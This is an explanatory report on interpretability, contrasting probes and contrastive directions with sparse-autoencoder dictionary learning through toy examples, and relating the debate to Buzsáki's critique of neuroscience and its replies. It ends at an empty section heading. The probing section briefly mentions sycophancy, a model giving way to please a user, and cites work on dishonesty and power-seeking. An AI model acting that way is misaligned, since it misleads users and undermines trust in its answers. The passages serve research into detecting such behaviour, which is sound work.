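# Inside-out and outside-in discovery of concepts in neural networks

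## How do the two approaches find a concept in a network?

Concept discovery is the branch of interpretability research (the study of how trained neural networks work inside) that looks for the categories a network uses. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into lists of numbers, layer after layer, and finally into an output. Engineers don't write these intermediate steps by hand. They design a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal values, often billions of them, until its outputs improve, so they can build a network without learning which distinctions it draws. A language model may well separate French from English, and it may also separate two kinds of text that no language has a word for.

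Outside-in methods start from a category that people already have, such as "French", and look for it in the network. Inside-out methods start from the numbers inside the network and break them into recurring parts, and researchers then work out what each part corresponds to. The starting point matters because a researcher who looks for a category can find numbers that match it and wrongly conclude that the network uses that category. The names come from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who made a similar complaint about his own field.

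The word "concept" has to cover both approaches, so here it means any category that a network's activity distinguishes, whether or not people have a word for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), similarly defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and adds that it need not have a natural human description.

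### Activations, directions and superposition

The list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input is an activation. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes an activation for every token at every layer. To get a single activation for a whole sentence, researchers often take the one at the final token. Real activations commonly have thousands of entries. Two are enough to show how the methods work, so imagine a network with two-number activations and four kinds of sentence:

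| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| French, formal | (2, 1) |
| French, informal | (2, 0) |
| English, formal | (0, 1) |
| English, informal | (0, 0) |

These are four points in a plane. Changing the language from English to French adds 2 to the first number, whatever the tone, and changing the tone from informal to formal adds 1 to the second number, whatever the language.

A direction is an arrow in this space, also written as a list of two numbers. For a direction $\phi$ of length 1, multiplying its entries by the matching entries of an activation $h$ and adding the products gives how far $h$ extends along $\phi$. This sum is written $\phi^\top h$. Along the direction (1, 0), it is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 for formal French and 0 for both English sentences. Researchers interpret this number as the strength of a concept, here something like "French".

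The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that networks store concepts this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits it into two parts, that a combination of concepts corresponds to the sum of their directions and that the intensity of a concept corresponds to length along its direction. The toy network satisfies both by construction, since formal French, (2, 1), is (2, 0) plus (0, 1). Real networks satisfy them only partly. Some studies have found that the strong version, on which every concept is a direction, is false for particular models. The success of simple linear methods supports the weak version, on which some concepts are directions. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. All the methods explained below return directions, so this doubt applies to both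 the outside-in and the inside-out ones. In their usual form, neither kind suits a concept that a network represents along a curve.

The most obvious directions to examine are the axes, each of which corresponds to one entry of the activation. In many layers, each entry is the output of one neuron. These neurons often respond to more than one concept, although early researchers hoped that each would stand for only one. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

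The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. For example, three concepts fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the strengths along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing negative numbers with zero gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the strengths are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts register at half their true strength. Superposition therefore works well only when concepts rarely occur together.

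A small trained network that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022 has the same structure. As Bereska and Gavves set it out, the input is a list $x$ of concept strengths, most of them zero at any moment. The network squeezes this list into a shorter one and then tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the more important concepts. The three-arrow example is this network with $b = 0$ and the arrows as the columns of $W$. In two dimensions, few directions can be almost perpendicular to each other, but that number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so an activation with thousands of entries could hold far more concepts than entries.

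For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis. Concepts might instead lie along directions that do not line up with the neurons, which would make neurons respond to unrelated things even in a network with enough neurons for every concept. Barez and colleagues cite work that found such polysemantic neurons in a network that did have enough. If superposition does hold, it rules out some search methods. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, cannot return more directions than there are dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues give this limit as a key reason researchers moved to methods that can return more.

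### Starting from a category

The commonest outside-in tool is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts a human category from activations. Someone first decides on the category, say French, and collects sentences with a class label for each: $y = 1$ for French, $y = 0$ for everything else. The researcher runs the sentences through the network and saves the activations at one layer. The network itself stays as it is. A logistic probe then turns each activation into a probability:

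$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The weights $w$ form a direction, $b$ shifts the threshold, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the predictions agree best with the class labels, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \big( y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \big)$$

In the toy network, $w = (3, 0)$ and $b = -3$ separate the French sentences from the English ones. Each French sentence gets a score of 3 × 2 − 3 = 3 and a probability of about 0.95, while each English sentence gets a score of −3 and a probability of about 0.05. The second weight is zero because both groups contain the same proportion of formal sentences, so formality doesn't help distinguish them. Larger weights would push the probabilities still closer to 1 and 0. In practice, researchers add a penalty to keep the weights from growing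 without limit, and the direction remains (1, 0).

High accuracy on sentences outside the training set shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it.

A still simpler method needs no training. The researcher collects two sets of inputs, $A$ and $B$, chosen to differ in one respect, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{h \in A} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{h \in B} h$$

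The two French activations average (2, 0.5) and the two English ones average (0, 0.5), so the contrastive direction for "French" is the difference, (2, 0). Formality contributes equally to both averages and cancels. Grouping the same four sentences by tone gives (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), the direction for "formal".

With a language model, the two sets are often matched pairs of texts. Barez and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way when a user objects. The first text in each pair expresses sticking to an honest assessment under pressure, and the second expresses changing the answer to please the user. The researcher feeds both texts to the model, records the activation at the final token of each at a chosen layer, subtracts the second activation from the first, and averages the differences over all pairs. The resulting direction should represent holding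 one's ground.

Such a direction also allows a test by intervention, known as steering. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and watches whether the output changes as expected. In the toy network, adding (2, 0) to the activation for formal English, (0, 1), gives (2, 1), which is exactly the activation for formal French. If the later layers of the network read the first number as language, the output should now come out in French. That would be evidence about use, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot supply.

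With both probes and contrastive directions, a person supplies a category and examples of it, and gets back one direction for that category. The same four sentences could yield a direction for language and another for tone, but only if someone thought to sort them by each.

### Starting from the activations

Dictionary learning skips the sorting and looks for a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that every activation is approximately a sum of only a few of them. The mathematics is older than modern neural networks and comes partly from neuroscience, where researchers proposed that brains represent information with small numbers of active signals. In the 1990s, Olshausen and Field used that principle to break natural images into parts, and found that the parts matched the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well.

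For language models the usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that a researcher trains on the activations of a larger one. The researcher first runs a large body of text through the model and stores the activations at one layer, without class labels of any kind. The SAE then processes each activation in two stages:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{out}} z$$

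The encoder, on the left, converts the activation $h$ into a longer list $z$ of coefficients, one for each dictionary entry. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each entry's direction by its coefficient and adds the results. The columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ are the dictionary. The researcher chooses how many columns to use, usually a multiple of the number of dimensions of $h$. Barez and colleagues list reported multiples of 2 to 16, depending on the layer.

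Training minimises, on average over all stored activations,

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the coefficients multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. The penalty favours solutions that leave most coefficients at zero, whereas without it the SAE could rebuild activations from any combination of entries. Penalising the number of active entries would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers also fix the length of each column at 1. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by halving every coefficient and doubling every column.

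Such an SAE with two dictionary entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), can rebuild the four toy activations exactly. Formal French gets the coefficients 2 and 1, informal French 2 and 0, formal English 0 and 1, and informal English 0 and 0. A tilted dictionary with entries along (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1, does worse. Informal French would need a coefficient of 1.41 on each entry, for a total of 2.83 instead of 2, and formal English would need a negative coefficient, which ReLU forbids. The sparsity penalty and the ban on negative coefficients are therefore together enough to pick out language and tone as the two parts of the data, without labels for either.

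Because the penalty depends on the size of the coefficients as well as their presence, it shrinks all of them. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss for informal French is lowest at a coefficient of 1.9 instead of the true 2. The reconstruction error contributes 0.01 and the penalty 0.38, for a total of 0.39, compared with 0.40 for perfect reconstruction. The TopK variant avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $W_{\text{in}} h + b_{\text{in}}$, setting the rest to zero. The researcher then chooses $k$ instead of $\lambda$. At $k = 2$ the toy dictionary works as before, but at $k = 1$ formal French is left with only its coefficient of 2 and becomes indistinguishable from informal French. Another variant, batch TopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can have more active entries than a simple one.

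A feature is an entry in a learned dictionary, meaning the entry's direction together with the inputs on which it is active. Usage varies widely. Sharkey and colleagues call the entry a "latent", while Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any geometric structure in the activations that is tied to a concept and influences behaviour.

In the toy example, the two approaches agree. The first feature points in the same direction as the difference of means for "French", and the second in the same direction as the one for "formal". But the dictionary doesn't label its features. It consists of two columns of numbers and a record of which sentences activate them, so someone has to read the sentences and decide what each feature represents. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe dictionary learning as an inversion of probing because human annotation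 comes after training instead of before it. They also point out that annotated examples for a probe can be reused for another model, whereas each new dictionary has to be interpreted from scratch.

The two approaches agree in large part because the example is simple. It has two concepts in two dimensions, no noise, and each combination of language and tone exactly once.

### Other names for the contrast

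Interpretability papers mostly use other terms for this contrast. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering from concept-based interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers decompose a network into components and then work out what each one does. In concept-based interpretability, they propose a set of concepts and then look for components that fit. Sharkey and colleagues also list pairs of terms that earlier authors used, including supervised and unsupervised, and top-down and bottom-up.

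Bereska and Gavves call concept-based interpretability top-down because it searches learned representations for high-level concepts. They call mechanistic interpretability bottom-up because it starts from small parts such as neurons, layers and connections. "Top-down" can be a criticism, but Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) use it for their own approach in *Representation Engineering*. They say the approach draws on cognitive neuroscience, and they present it as a way to make progress on problems such as honesty and power-seeking. Starting from the concept of honesty makes sense if the worry is that models are dishonest.

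Davies and Khakzar prefer the terms "supervised" and "unsupervised", depending on whether people define the properties in advance. These terms come closest to outside-in and inside-out, but the match is imperfect. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method from 2023, is unsupervised in that it looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without being told which are which. It relies on the condition that the probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation should sum to one. But the researcher still chooses truth as the concept to look for and builds pairs of opposed statements around it, so Sharkey and colleagues discuss the method alongside probes. This report classes it as outside-in.

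The term "mechanistic" is even less helpful for distinguishing the two approaches, because authors disagree about what it covers. Sharkey and colleagues count both approaches as mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues exclude probing on its own because it yields correlations, but include it when researchers add interventions. Their distinction between correlation and cause is separate from the question of where the categories came from, since steering can test a direction from a probe and a direction from a dictionary equally well.

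### Olah's case for starting without a theory

Chris Olah, whose studies of vision models helped found the field, makes the best-known argument for working from the bottom up. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal note on the aims of his research, he concedes that studying small pieces of a network "without an a priori theory" looks strange when one could go straight to the questions one cares about. He does so because neural networks are easy to misinterpret. A network contains an enormous amount of computation, and much of it correlates with any plausible hypothesis, so a researcher who searches top-down for supporting evidence will often find some even when the hypothesis is wrong.

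Olah's example is a vision model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. As one would expect, such models reliably contain a dog-head detector. The layers just before it contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very accurately. A researcher who trains a linear probe on one of these earlier layers will therefore find a "dog detector", although the layer may not be best understood as having one yet. Suppose the layer holds one number each for snout, fur and eyes, equal to 1 when the part is present and 0 otherwise. A probe with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.5 adds these numbers and responds only when all three parts are present, so the researcher credits the layer with a combination that the probe computed.

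Working from small pieces is meant to prevent this. Olah holds that if a circuit (a group of connected components that carries out one step) is small enough, claims about its behaviour become a matter of mathematical reasoning. Such claims would give the field a foundation for checking larger ones. But they cover very little of what a model does, and Olah calls the hope of building up from them to the whole model highly speculative.

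In the dog-head example, the category was sound and the model did have a dog-head detector, but the probe pointed to the wrong place. The example therefore shows false confirmation rather than the error of overlooking a category that the network has and the researcher lacks. Davies and Khakzar address the second error more directly, arguing that even a perfect probing method could miss the properties that matter most to a model if nobody probed for them. They note that early work on language models concentrated on traditional linguistic categories, such as parts of speech, with no particular reason to think that these best explain what a model does.

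Sharkey and colleagues describe cases where a researcher's first guess would have been wrong. Some image classifiers recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) solved the task using a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. Probing the network for "carrying the one" would have been reasonable, but the network did not use that method.

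When Olah wrote, superposition still blocked this kind of analysis in language models, because their neurons did not correspond to single concepts. Sparse autoencoders became the main attempt to get past this obstacle, but they only partly fit the programme. Researchers who use them start with no theory of which concepts exist, but they do assume that a concept is a direction active on few inputs. This is a far weaker assumption than a list of categories.

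### What it means to impose an ontology

An ontology here is the set of categories into which a person or system divides a domain. For example, a grammarian divides words into nouns, verbs and so on, while a language model's activations may divide them differently. A researcher imposes an ontology on a network when the categories they report in its activity come mostly from their own procedure rather than from the activity itself.

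A researcher can start from a human category without imposing it on the network. The probe for "French" works only because French and English sentences have different activations. If their activations were the same, no choice of weights would separate them. But this dependence on the network can be weak. For example, the category "French or formal" includes every toy sentence except informal English. A probe with weights (1, 1) and $b = -0.5$ gives the four sentences scores of 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and so classifies all of them correctly. A researcher who tested this category would therefore find a direction for it, even though nothing about the toy network suggests that it groups sentences this way.

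The inside-out approach has a similar difficulty, which Barez and colleagues discuss as the ontology question. They point out that labeling a feature a "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human choice, and that more than one description can fit the same causal evidence. The following classification, which is this reference's own, has five points where a researcher's categories can enter a result.

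The first step is *choosing categories*. Probes and contrastive directions require this step, but an SAE can be trained without it. Researchers may still have to choose categories later, when they use the SAE's features. For example, circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network that carry out a task, can use SAE features as its building blocks, but it starts with a task that people have defined. Sharkey and colleagues explicitly call this a concept-based step.

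The choice of data affects both approaches. If all the French sentences in a contrast were formal and all the English ones informal, the difference of means would be (2, 1), which mixes language and tone under the label "French". An SAE's dictionary also depends on the data, even though no one chooses its categories. When trained on the French sentences alone, the two-entry SAE minimizes its total coefficients with one entry along (2, 1) and another along (2, 0), each active on a single sentence. The coefficients are 2.24 and 2, for a total of 4.24, whereas the earlier dictionary would need 5. The SAE then has one feature for formal French and one for informal French, but none for formality itself.

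The next step is *fixing the form of the decomposition*, which means choosing whether concepts are directions, how many entries the dictionary has, and how heavily to penalise extra coefficients. If the SAE is allowed a third entry on the full set of four sentences, it gains by using it for formal French, because one coefficient of 2.24 replaces a 2 and a 1, lowering the total from 6 to 5.24. In a comparison of two kinds of network design, Barez and colleagues separate semantic constraints, which are predefined human concepts, from structural ones such as sparsity. The distinction is useful here because a structural constraint contains no human category but still helps determine whether language and tone come out as two features or three.

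In the inside-out approach, a person or a language model *names* a feature after finding it. They label it with a word or sentence, usually after looking at the inputs on which the feature is most active. The first feature of the toy dictionary is active on two sentences, both French, so "French", "Romance language" and "not English" all fit. The four sentences in the example are not enough to determine which label is right, and a reader who sees only the chosen label won't know that others also fit. A probe has a name from the start, but that name may be broader than what the examples tested.

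The last entry point is *reporting*, the selection of what to show. A probing study may publish only the categories that worked. A dictionary leaves more room for selection because it can be very large. The largest SAE study that Davies and Khakzar knew of in 2024 extracted up to 34 million features from one language model. They highlight a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which was active on text about the bridge in many languages and on pictures of it. They say it is unclear what proportion of the other features is as easy to interpret.

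## What was Buzsáki's critique of neuroscience, and does it carry over to networks?

György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist at New York University who studies memory and brain rhythms, wrote his critique in 2001 as an invited review for a prominent journal. One reviewer was enthusiastic and the other dismissive, and the journal rejected it. Nearly two decades later he sent the same text to eNeuro, which published it with a new preface as *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (2020). By then he had expanded the argument into a book, *The Brain from Inside Out* (2019).

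### Searching the brain for inherited words

Neuroscientists who study behaviour usually start with a word such as "attention", "emotion" or "will" and look for brain activity that goes with it. Buzsáki objects that philosophers and psychologists arrived at these words before neuroscience existed, largely by introspection, and that nothing guarantees each one matches a separate mechanism in the brain. Researchers nevertheless treat them as real things with definite boundaries and try to find where in the brain they reside. The explanations also become circular, as when people are said to remember because they have memory and to have memory because they remember.

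Buzsáki compares this practice with that of Franz Joseph Gall, who in 1809 assigned the supposed faculties of the mind to regions of the brain. Gall used the most fashionable terms of his day, and Buzsáki doubts that today's terms, such as "moral judgment" and "religious belief", are much safer. He also points out that there are far more such terms than distinct brain areas, but this is a weaker point because one area can take part in many functions.

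Buzsáki illustrates the problem with an imagined experiment on greediness. Researchers scan the brains of people following instructions meant to make them greedy, and find that activity changes in three areas. If one of the three is the prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies linked to complex behaviour, the result seems to confirm that greed depends on it. If all three lie below the cortex, the result seems even more interesting because nobody expected it. The researchers can publish either result, but they have learned only that activity in three areas changes when people follow these particular instructions.

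Some of the difficulties are technical. Greed may have raised people's heart rates or changed their breathing, and those changes may have caused the activity. The activity may also have originated elsewhere and only passed through the three areas. Better experiments could resolve these problems, but they could not settle whether the task measured greed or instead selfishness, stinginess or acquisitiveness, because nobody agreed beforehand on how to distinguish greed from these related concepts. Other languages may also distinguish them differently.

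The same objection would apply to a probe for greed in a language model. Suppose the probe separates passages about greedy characters from passages about generous ones. A researcher can make sure that both sets mention money equally often, but if every greedy character is also selfish, the probe's accuracy is the same whether it is called a probe for greed or for selfishness.

### Fifty years of names for one brain rhythm

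Buzsáki's main example comes from his own career. Theta oscillations are a rhythm in the electrical activity of the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation. His teacher Endre Grastyán, who worked with cats, connected theta with the orienting response, in which an animal turns its attention to something new. Others proposed attention, perception or working memory. In 1969 Cornelius Vanderwolf, who worked with rats, claimed that theta accompanies voluntary movement. The two camps thus disagreed about whether the rhythm was tied to the brain's input or its output.

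Buzsáki and others tried to refute Vanderwolf by finding theta in animals that were not moving. Each time, critics answered that the animal was planning to move. Nobody could measure planning separately, so no result could count against the claim. After half a century and hundreds of experiments, researchers still had no widely accepted term for what theta does.

Unlike the greediness experiment, this dispute started from the brain. Theta is a clear physiological pattern, and the dispute began when researchers tried to describe its function. Buzsáki remarks that even bottom-up research routinely takes its descriptions from existing psychological vocabulary. He also cites gamma oscillations, a faster rhythm that different authors have connected with consciousness, arousal and even slow-wave sleep. His remark about vocabulary matters more for dictionary learning than anything else in the essay,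 because researchers who find a feature without labels still have to describe it afterwards.

Buzsáki's own answer to the theta dispute was to use broader classes of behaviour. Most of the proposed terms describe preparatory behaviour, such as approaching or exploring, while theta is absent during behaviour that completes something, such as eating. In a debate with the cognitive neuroscientist David Poeppel on the podcast Brain Inspired, he recalled applying this distinction to a long-running argument over whether an animal that approaches a loudspeaker signalling food is preparing to eat or treating the loudspeaker as food. He recorded from the hippocampus, found theta, and concluded within an hour that the behaviour was preparatory. The recording settled a question that watching the animal had not, but the two classes came from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who had described them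 in 1906.

### A way to measure how well a label fits

Buzsáki thought that the field could not settle such disputes because it had no measure of error. Researchers counted a label as confirmed when several laboratories agreed on it. He proposed to record many neurons at once and to predict each cell's spikes (its brief electrical pulses) in two ways, from the animal's behaviour and from the activity of the other neurons. The gap between the two predictions is the error of the behavioural description. He gives no formula, but one could write it as

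$$E = R^2_{\text{neurons}} - R^2_{\text{behaviour}}$$

where each $R^2$ is the share of the variation in a cell's firing that the prediction accounts for.

Some cells in the hippocampus fire mainly when a rat is in a particular place. Suppose the rat's position accounts for 50% of the variation in one such cell's firing, and the activity of the surrounding neurons accounts for 80%. The error is then 30 percentage points, and "position" leaves out something that the surrounding neurons respond to, perhaps a smell or a past experience. If the cells only tracked position, the error would be small.

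The measure can show that a label is incomplete, which the greediness experiment could not. But if a smell is always in the same place, "smell" and "place" score equally well. If the researcher records too few neurons, the first term is too low and the label looks better than it is. A researcher also still has to propose "position" before anyone can score it. Buzsáki hoped such measurements would eventually lead to a new vocabulary based on the brain, but he did not explain how the new terms would arise.

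### Poeppel and Adolfi's reply

eNeuro printed a reply alongside the essay. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, agree that much research on brain and behaviour is poor and that researchers often mistake locating something for explaining it. But they think Buzsáki has chosen an easy target. "Greed" and "will" are everyday words, and cognitive scientists have moved well beyond them. Researchers on language, for example, have divided the understanding of speech into units such as syllables and morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Comparisons between languages, studies of how children learn to speak and studies of brain injury all support these units, and experiments have since found neural activity that corresponds to some of them. A category from outside the brain can be a good one if researchers have refined it and tested it.

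Poeppel and Adolfi also reject the idea that evidence from the brain outranks evidence from behaviour. Buzsáki pointed out in his book that molecular genetics got rid of "élan vital", the vital force once supposed to explain how a seed becomes a tree. They reply that the old idea was right on an important point, that something inside the organism drives growth. They add, quoting Richard Dawkins, that biologists inferred the main principles of genetics from the outside, long before anyone thought seriously about the molecular structure of the gene.

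Poeppel and Adolfi's central argument compares two kinds of question. An outside-in researcher asks what the mechanism for some ability is, such as how a barn owl locates a mouse in the dark by sound alone. An inside-out researcher has to ask the reverse, "What is Y a mechanism for?" In one part of the owl's brain, the nucleus laminaris, signals from the two ears arrive along fibres of systematically varying length, and so with varying delays. The inside-out researcher would have to ask what this arrangement is for. Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone would have described the fibres so precisely without already suspecting that they were involved in locating sounds. The inside-out question seems sensible only because the person asking it already has a good idea of the answer.

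They find the same pattern in Buzsáki's own writing and call it the "implementation sandwich". He introduces a psychological idea, describes the neurons, and then returns to psychology with a more detailed idea. For example, he carefully details the physiology of sharp-wave ripples, which are short bursts of activity in the hippocampus, and then interprets them as a subconscious search through the past for ways to predict the future. Poeppel and Adolfi accept that the physiology came first, but nothing in the timing of the ripples suggests a search through the past, an idea that came from psychology.

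Their most general claim is that the criteria for what is interesting always come from outside the system under study. A brain has countless measurable properties, and even a researcher who starts from the brain must choose among them. This seems right, and it means that no method can start from nothing. But some criteria assume more than others. "Look for regular rhythms" and "look for greed" both come from outside the brain, but only the second specifies a psychological category in advance. The sparsity penalty of an SAE is like the first, since it doesn't specify such a category.

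### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Poeppel and Adolfi cite an experiment on a computer chip as evidence that the step from hardware to function is hard. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the methods of neuroscience to study the processor of an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely. A simulation gave Jonas and Kording the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which is far more complete than any record neuroscientists have of a brain.

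One analysis grouped the transistors by how they were connected and found several apparent types, including one that stores information and one that controls the chip's registers (its small internal memories). But the transistors are all physically the same type, and the groups did not show how the chip reads and carries out instructions.

Jonas and Kording then removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Transistors carry out small operations such as addition, and one game may happen to depend on an operation that the other two don't need. A naive researcher might wrongly conclude from such a result that the chip has a transistor specifically for Donkey Kong.

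Poeppel and Adolfi conclude that inferring what a chip does from measurements of its hardware is impossible, extremely difficult or a matter of luck. Jonas and Kording claim more narrowly that the analytic methods then popular in neuroscience do not lead to understanding, however much data one has. They add that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running whole games.

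That suggestion also complicates the use of the study against Buzsáki. "Donkey Kong" is a category from outside the chip, so looking for the parts responsible for it is an outside-in search. The search went wrong in the way he describes, by finding parts that matched a category the chip doesn't use. The grouping by connections was closer to an inside-out search. It picked out a real difference in function, but Jonas and Kording could recognise that difference because they already knew what registers were. So the experiment counts against using either approach alone.

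### What Buzsáki conceded

Buzsáki has since given up the strongest reading of his essay. In the 2020 preface, he accepts his reviewers' point that new recording techniques cannot replace theory. In the Brain Inspired debate, he went further and agreed that researchers always bring earlier ideas to an experiment. He also denied that anyone could understand the brain by building up from its elements. When categories compete, he wants researchers to make the final choice between them based on brain mechanisms.

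He gave memory, planning and imagination as an example. Textbooks treat them in separate chapters, yet recordings and brain scans suggest that recalling the past and planning the future use the same structures, and perhaps the same mechanisms. If so, neuroscientists might merge the three categories into one. The terms would have come from psychology, but neuroscientists would have used brain data to change how they are divided. Poeppel objected that this still ranks brain data above behavioural data, and that neuroscientists may also be wrong about their own basic units, including the neuron.

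Buzsáki and Poeppel also disagreed about how to interpret a case that both consider a success. Listeners have to divide continuous speech into pieces, and they may use brain rhythms to do it. Buzsáki stressed that he and others had worked out these rhythms without thinking about language. Poeppel answered that the rhythms became useful for explaining speech because researchers already knew what problem listeners have to solve. Both points are true and compatible, since researchers found the rhythms without the category of speech segmentation but needed that category to say what the rhythms were for.

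Some neuroscientists have tried to get the categories themselves from data. Poldrack, Mumford and colleagues (2012), in *Discovering Relations Between Mind, Brain, and Mental Disorders Using Topic Mapping*, mined a large database of brain-imaging results to find the structure of mental functions and how they map onto brain systems. The analysis confirmed many current ideas and added some new ones about particular brain systems. The paper used topic models, which look for groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. These models can regroup a field's vocabulary in ways that nobody planned, but each group still consists of words that researchers were already using.

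### The same debate about neural networks

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), including Poeppel, extend the argument to artificial networks in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They treat Olah's case for working without a prior theory as a parallel to Buzsáki's, because both respond to the fear that a wrong theory will mislead the researcher. They also repeat the earlier objection that someone who works from the bottom up still chooses which parts of the network to examine, which inputs to vary and which changes in behaviour to count, and that a human observer interprets the results.

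The unit of analysis is a good example, because the move from single neurons to directions replaced one assumption about how networks store information with another. In their own comparison of interpretability with neuroscience, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list three assumptions behind the bottom-up approach: that features are the basic unit, that they combine into circuits, and that the same features and circuits recur in different models. Any of these could be false, though they are assumptions about how networks are organized rather than categories like greed.

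Vilas and colleagues recommend working from both a model's abilities and its internal parts. Researchers first define an ability precisely. In the example of recalling facts, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris, and a model has the ability if it can supply the attribute when given the other two. Researchers then propose a series of steps that would produce the ability, work out which basic operations the steps need, and look for parts of the network that could perform them. A finding at one level can force a change at another. For instance, if no part of the network could carry out a proposed step, researchers have to revise the proposal.

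The definition is a human category. A language model may not store facts as triples, and it may not treat "capital" as one relation across all countries. Vilas and colleagues allow for this by treating every definition as a hypothesis. They also ask for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would probably fail, and suggest comparing the predictions with those for an untrained network. This is much better than the greediness experiment, in which any outcome would have been accepted. But a severe test can only reject or keep a category that someone has proposed, so it doesn't help researchers find new ones.

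### Buzsáki's method without his theory

Buzsáki's inside-out view is also a theory of how brains work, and dictionary learning uses almost none of that theory. In *How the Brain ‘Constructs’ the Outside World* (Scientific American, 2022), he argues that perception depends on action. In his account, brain networks constantly produce their own patterns of activity, most of which mean nothing at first. A pattern acquires meaning when the action it leads to proves useful, which Buzsáki calls grounding. For example, a baby happens to say "te-te", a parent hands over a teddy bear, and the sound comes to mean the bear.

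One of his experiments shows why he thinks so. He and Eva Pastalkova trained rats to alternate between the left and right arms of a maze, with 15 seconds in a running wheel before each choice. While a rat ran in the wheel, many hippocampal neurons fired briefly one after another, and the order of firing predicted which arm it would choose next. If these neurons simply represented places, a few of them should have fired continuously, since the rat stayed in one spot. Buzsáki concludes that the brain generated the sequence internally.

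For contrast, Buzsáki describes the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who showed animals lines and edges and recorded which neurons responded. Only the scientist sees both the picture and the firing, so only the scientist can match them. Dictionary learning has the same design, since researchers supply the text and then match it to the network's activity. By Buzsáki's standards, it is therefore outside-in, even though nobody labels the text beforehand. He also regards artificial neural networks as products of outside-in thinking, because they begin as blank slates and training writes experience onto them.

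Interpretability therefore shares Buzsáki's advice on method, which is to start from the recorded activity and treat it as possible evidence against the categories people bring to it. That advice can be sound even if his theory of the brain is wrong. One demand connected with the theory is still useful for networks. In the podcast debate, he said that researchers who find a correlation should also show that some later part of the brain uses the pattern. In a network, the corresponding parts are the later layers, and steering is one way to check whether they respond to a direction.

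### Networks are easier to test than brains

Vilas and colleagues note that artificial networks are far more accessible than brains. Researchers can record every activation, rerun the same input, and change one number while keeping the rest fixed. This solves much of the technical half of the greediness problem. Networks have no heartbeat or breathing that could go unobserved, and researchers can find out whether activity in one part depends on another by cutting the connection between them.

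Full access to a network also simplifies Buzsáki's error measure. The earlier layers determine each activation exactly, so in principle they can predict it perfectly, and the error is just the part of the activation that the label doesn't explain. In the toy network of French and English sentences, adding the two numbers in each activation gives 3 for formal French, 2 for informal French, 1 for formal English and 0 for informal English. Someone who calls this sum "French" would predict the averages, 2.5 for the French sentences and 0.5 for the English ones. These predictions account for 80% of the variance in the sum, and tone accounts for the other 20%. The label "French" would explain all of the variance in the first number alone.

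But the games chip was just as accessible, and complete recordings were not enough to explain it. Access lets a researcher test labels more thoroughly and discard bad ones sooner, but it doesn't produce better labels. Even with full access, a researcher cannot distinguish "greed" from "selfishness" if the two occur together in every test text.

### Language models learn from human writing

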